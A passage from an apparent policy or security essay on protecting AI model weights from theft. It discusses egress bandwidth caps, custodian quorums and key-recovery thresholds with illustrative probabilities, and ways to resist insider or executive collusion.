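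Finally, the cap has to cover every route by which the weights could leave. A backup link, a maintenance connection or a drive that someone carries out would each bypass it, so the lab has to list them in the inventory as routes to the weights.

The cap also has to be high enough to serve customers. At 100 megabits per second, the store could send about 12 million characters of plain text every second, which is probably plenty for a smaller service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* found that text compresses very well while weights generally don't, so a lab that compresses its text output could set a lower cap and still serve its customers. Images and video need far more capacity, so a lab might generate them on separate machines.

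### If the quorum is too slow

In some disasters, waking three people to form a quorum would take too long. This is the usual objection to quorums, and the standard US security controls on which the draft SL5 standard builds tell organisations to consider it. If a model is helping someone attack a hospital, the person on duty has to be able to stop the model alone. In the invented lab, that person can do so, and can also rebuild most failed machines with one colleague, so the quorum delays only a few kinds of recovery.

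Those delays could still be expensive, especially at night, when custodians are harder to reach. The lab could pay two custodians to be on call, or keep a second copy of the key hardware running at the other site, so that it wouldn't need the quorum if it lost one. The second copy would be the better option because it prevents the emergency. Lowering the threshold to two would be cheaper but would make theft easier at all times.

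### If losing the keys costs more than theft

A lab that loses the key to an encrypted model has effectively lost the model. Microsoft warns that losing the security domain can permanently cut off access to a hardware security module. Training a replacement model might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab's managers may reasonably fear that cost more than a theft they might never notice.

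The choice of threshold depends on how likely loss and theft are, as well as on how much each would cost. Suppose each of five custodians has a 2% chance of losing a recovery key before anyone notices, and an intruder has a 5% chance of compromising each custodian. If recovery requires three of the five keys, the chance of losing the master key's backup is about 1 in 13,000, and the chance of theft is about 1 in 860. Lowering the threshold to two would almost eliminate the risk of loss but raise the chance of theft to 1 in 44. On these invented figures, the lower threshold would reduce the lab's expected costs only if losing the model cost more than about 280 times as much as having it stolen.

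That comparison assumes that custodians lose their keys independently, but the worst losses will probably have a shared cause. One faulty batch could make all five hardware keys fail at once, and a damaged backup would make every recovery key useless. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help in either case. The lab could reduce the first risk by buying keys from two manufacturers, and the second by rebuilding a test module every few months using the real backup procedure. It could also keep a second encrypted copy of the model under a separate master key, but that would give intruders another key to steal.

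Losing some models also matters less than losing others. A lab that has already trained a successor may prefer to risk losing the old model than to risk its theft, because a thief could still do harm with it. For a new model halfway through training, the lab might accept slightly weaker protection of the keys in return for more backups.

### If the insiders collude

Three dishonest custodians can satisfy a quorum of three. The draft SL5 standard quotes advice to rotate custodians' duties so that the same people don't approve each other's requests for years. Its lead authors also doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough to resist the most capable states, and suggest governments may have to be involved.

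In the invented lab, three colluding custodians who asked to analyse the weights would have to keep the other two from objecting for 72 hours while the monitoring company watched. They would have a better chance if they approved a malicious program and called it a routine update, but they would still have to get it past the people who build the second copy, who would see the same code, and past everybody else during the 24-hour wait. Even then, the program would need 22 hours to send out the model at the full cap.

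The custodians' managers could be a greater danger than the custodians. An executive who can replace three custodians on Monday could have the weights by Thursday. The lab should therefore delay any change to the list of custodians for at least as long as it delays a request to analyse the weights, and show the change to the existing custodians and the outside auditor before it takes effect. A board determined to change these rules could still do so, and the delay means only that someone outside the lab will know about the change before the weights leave.
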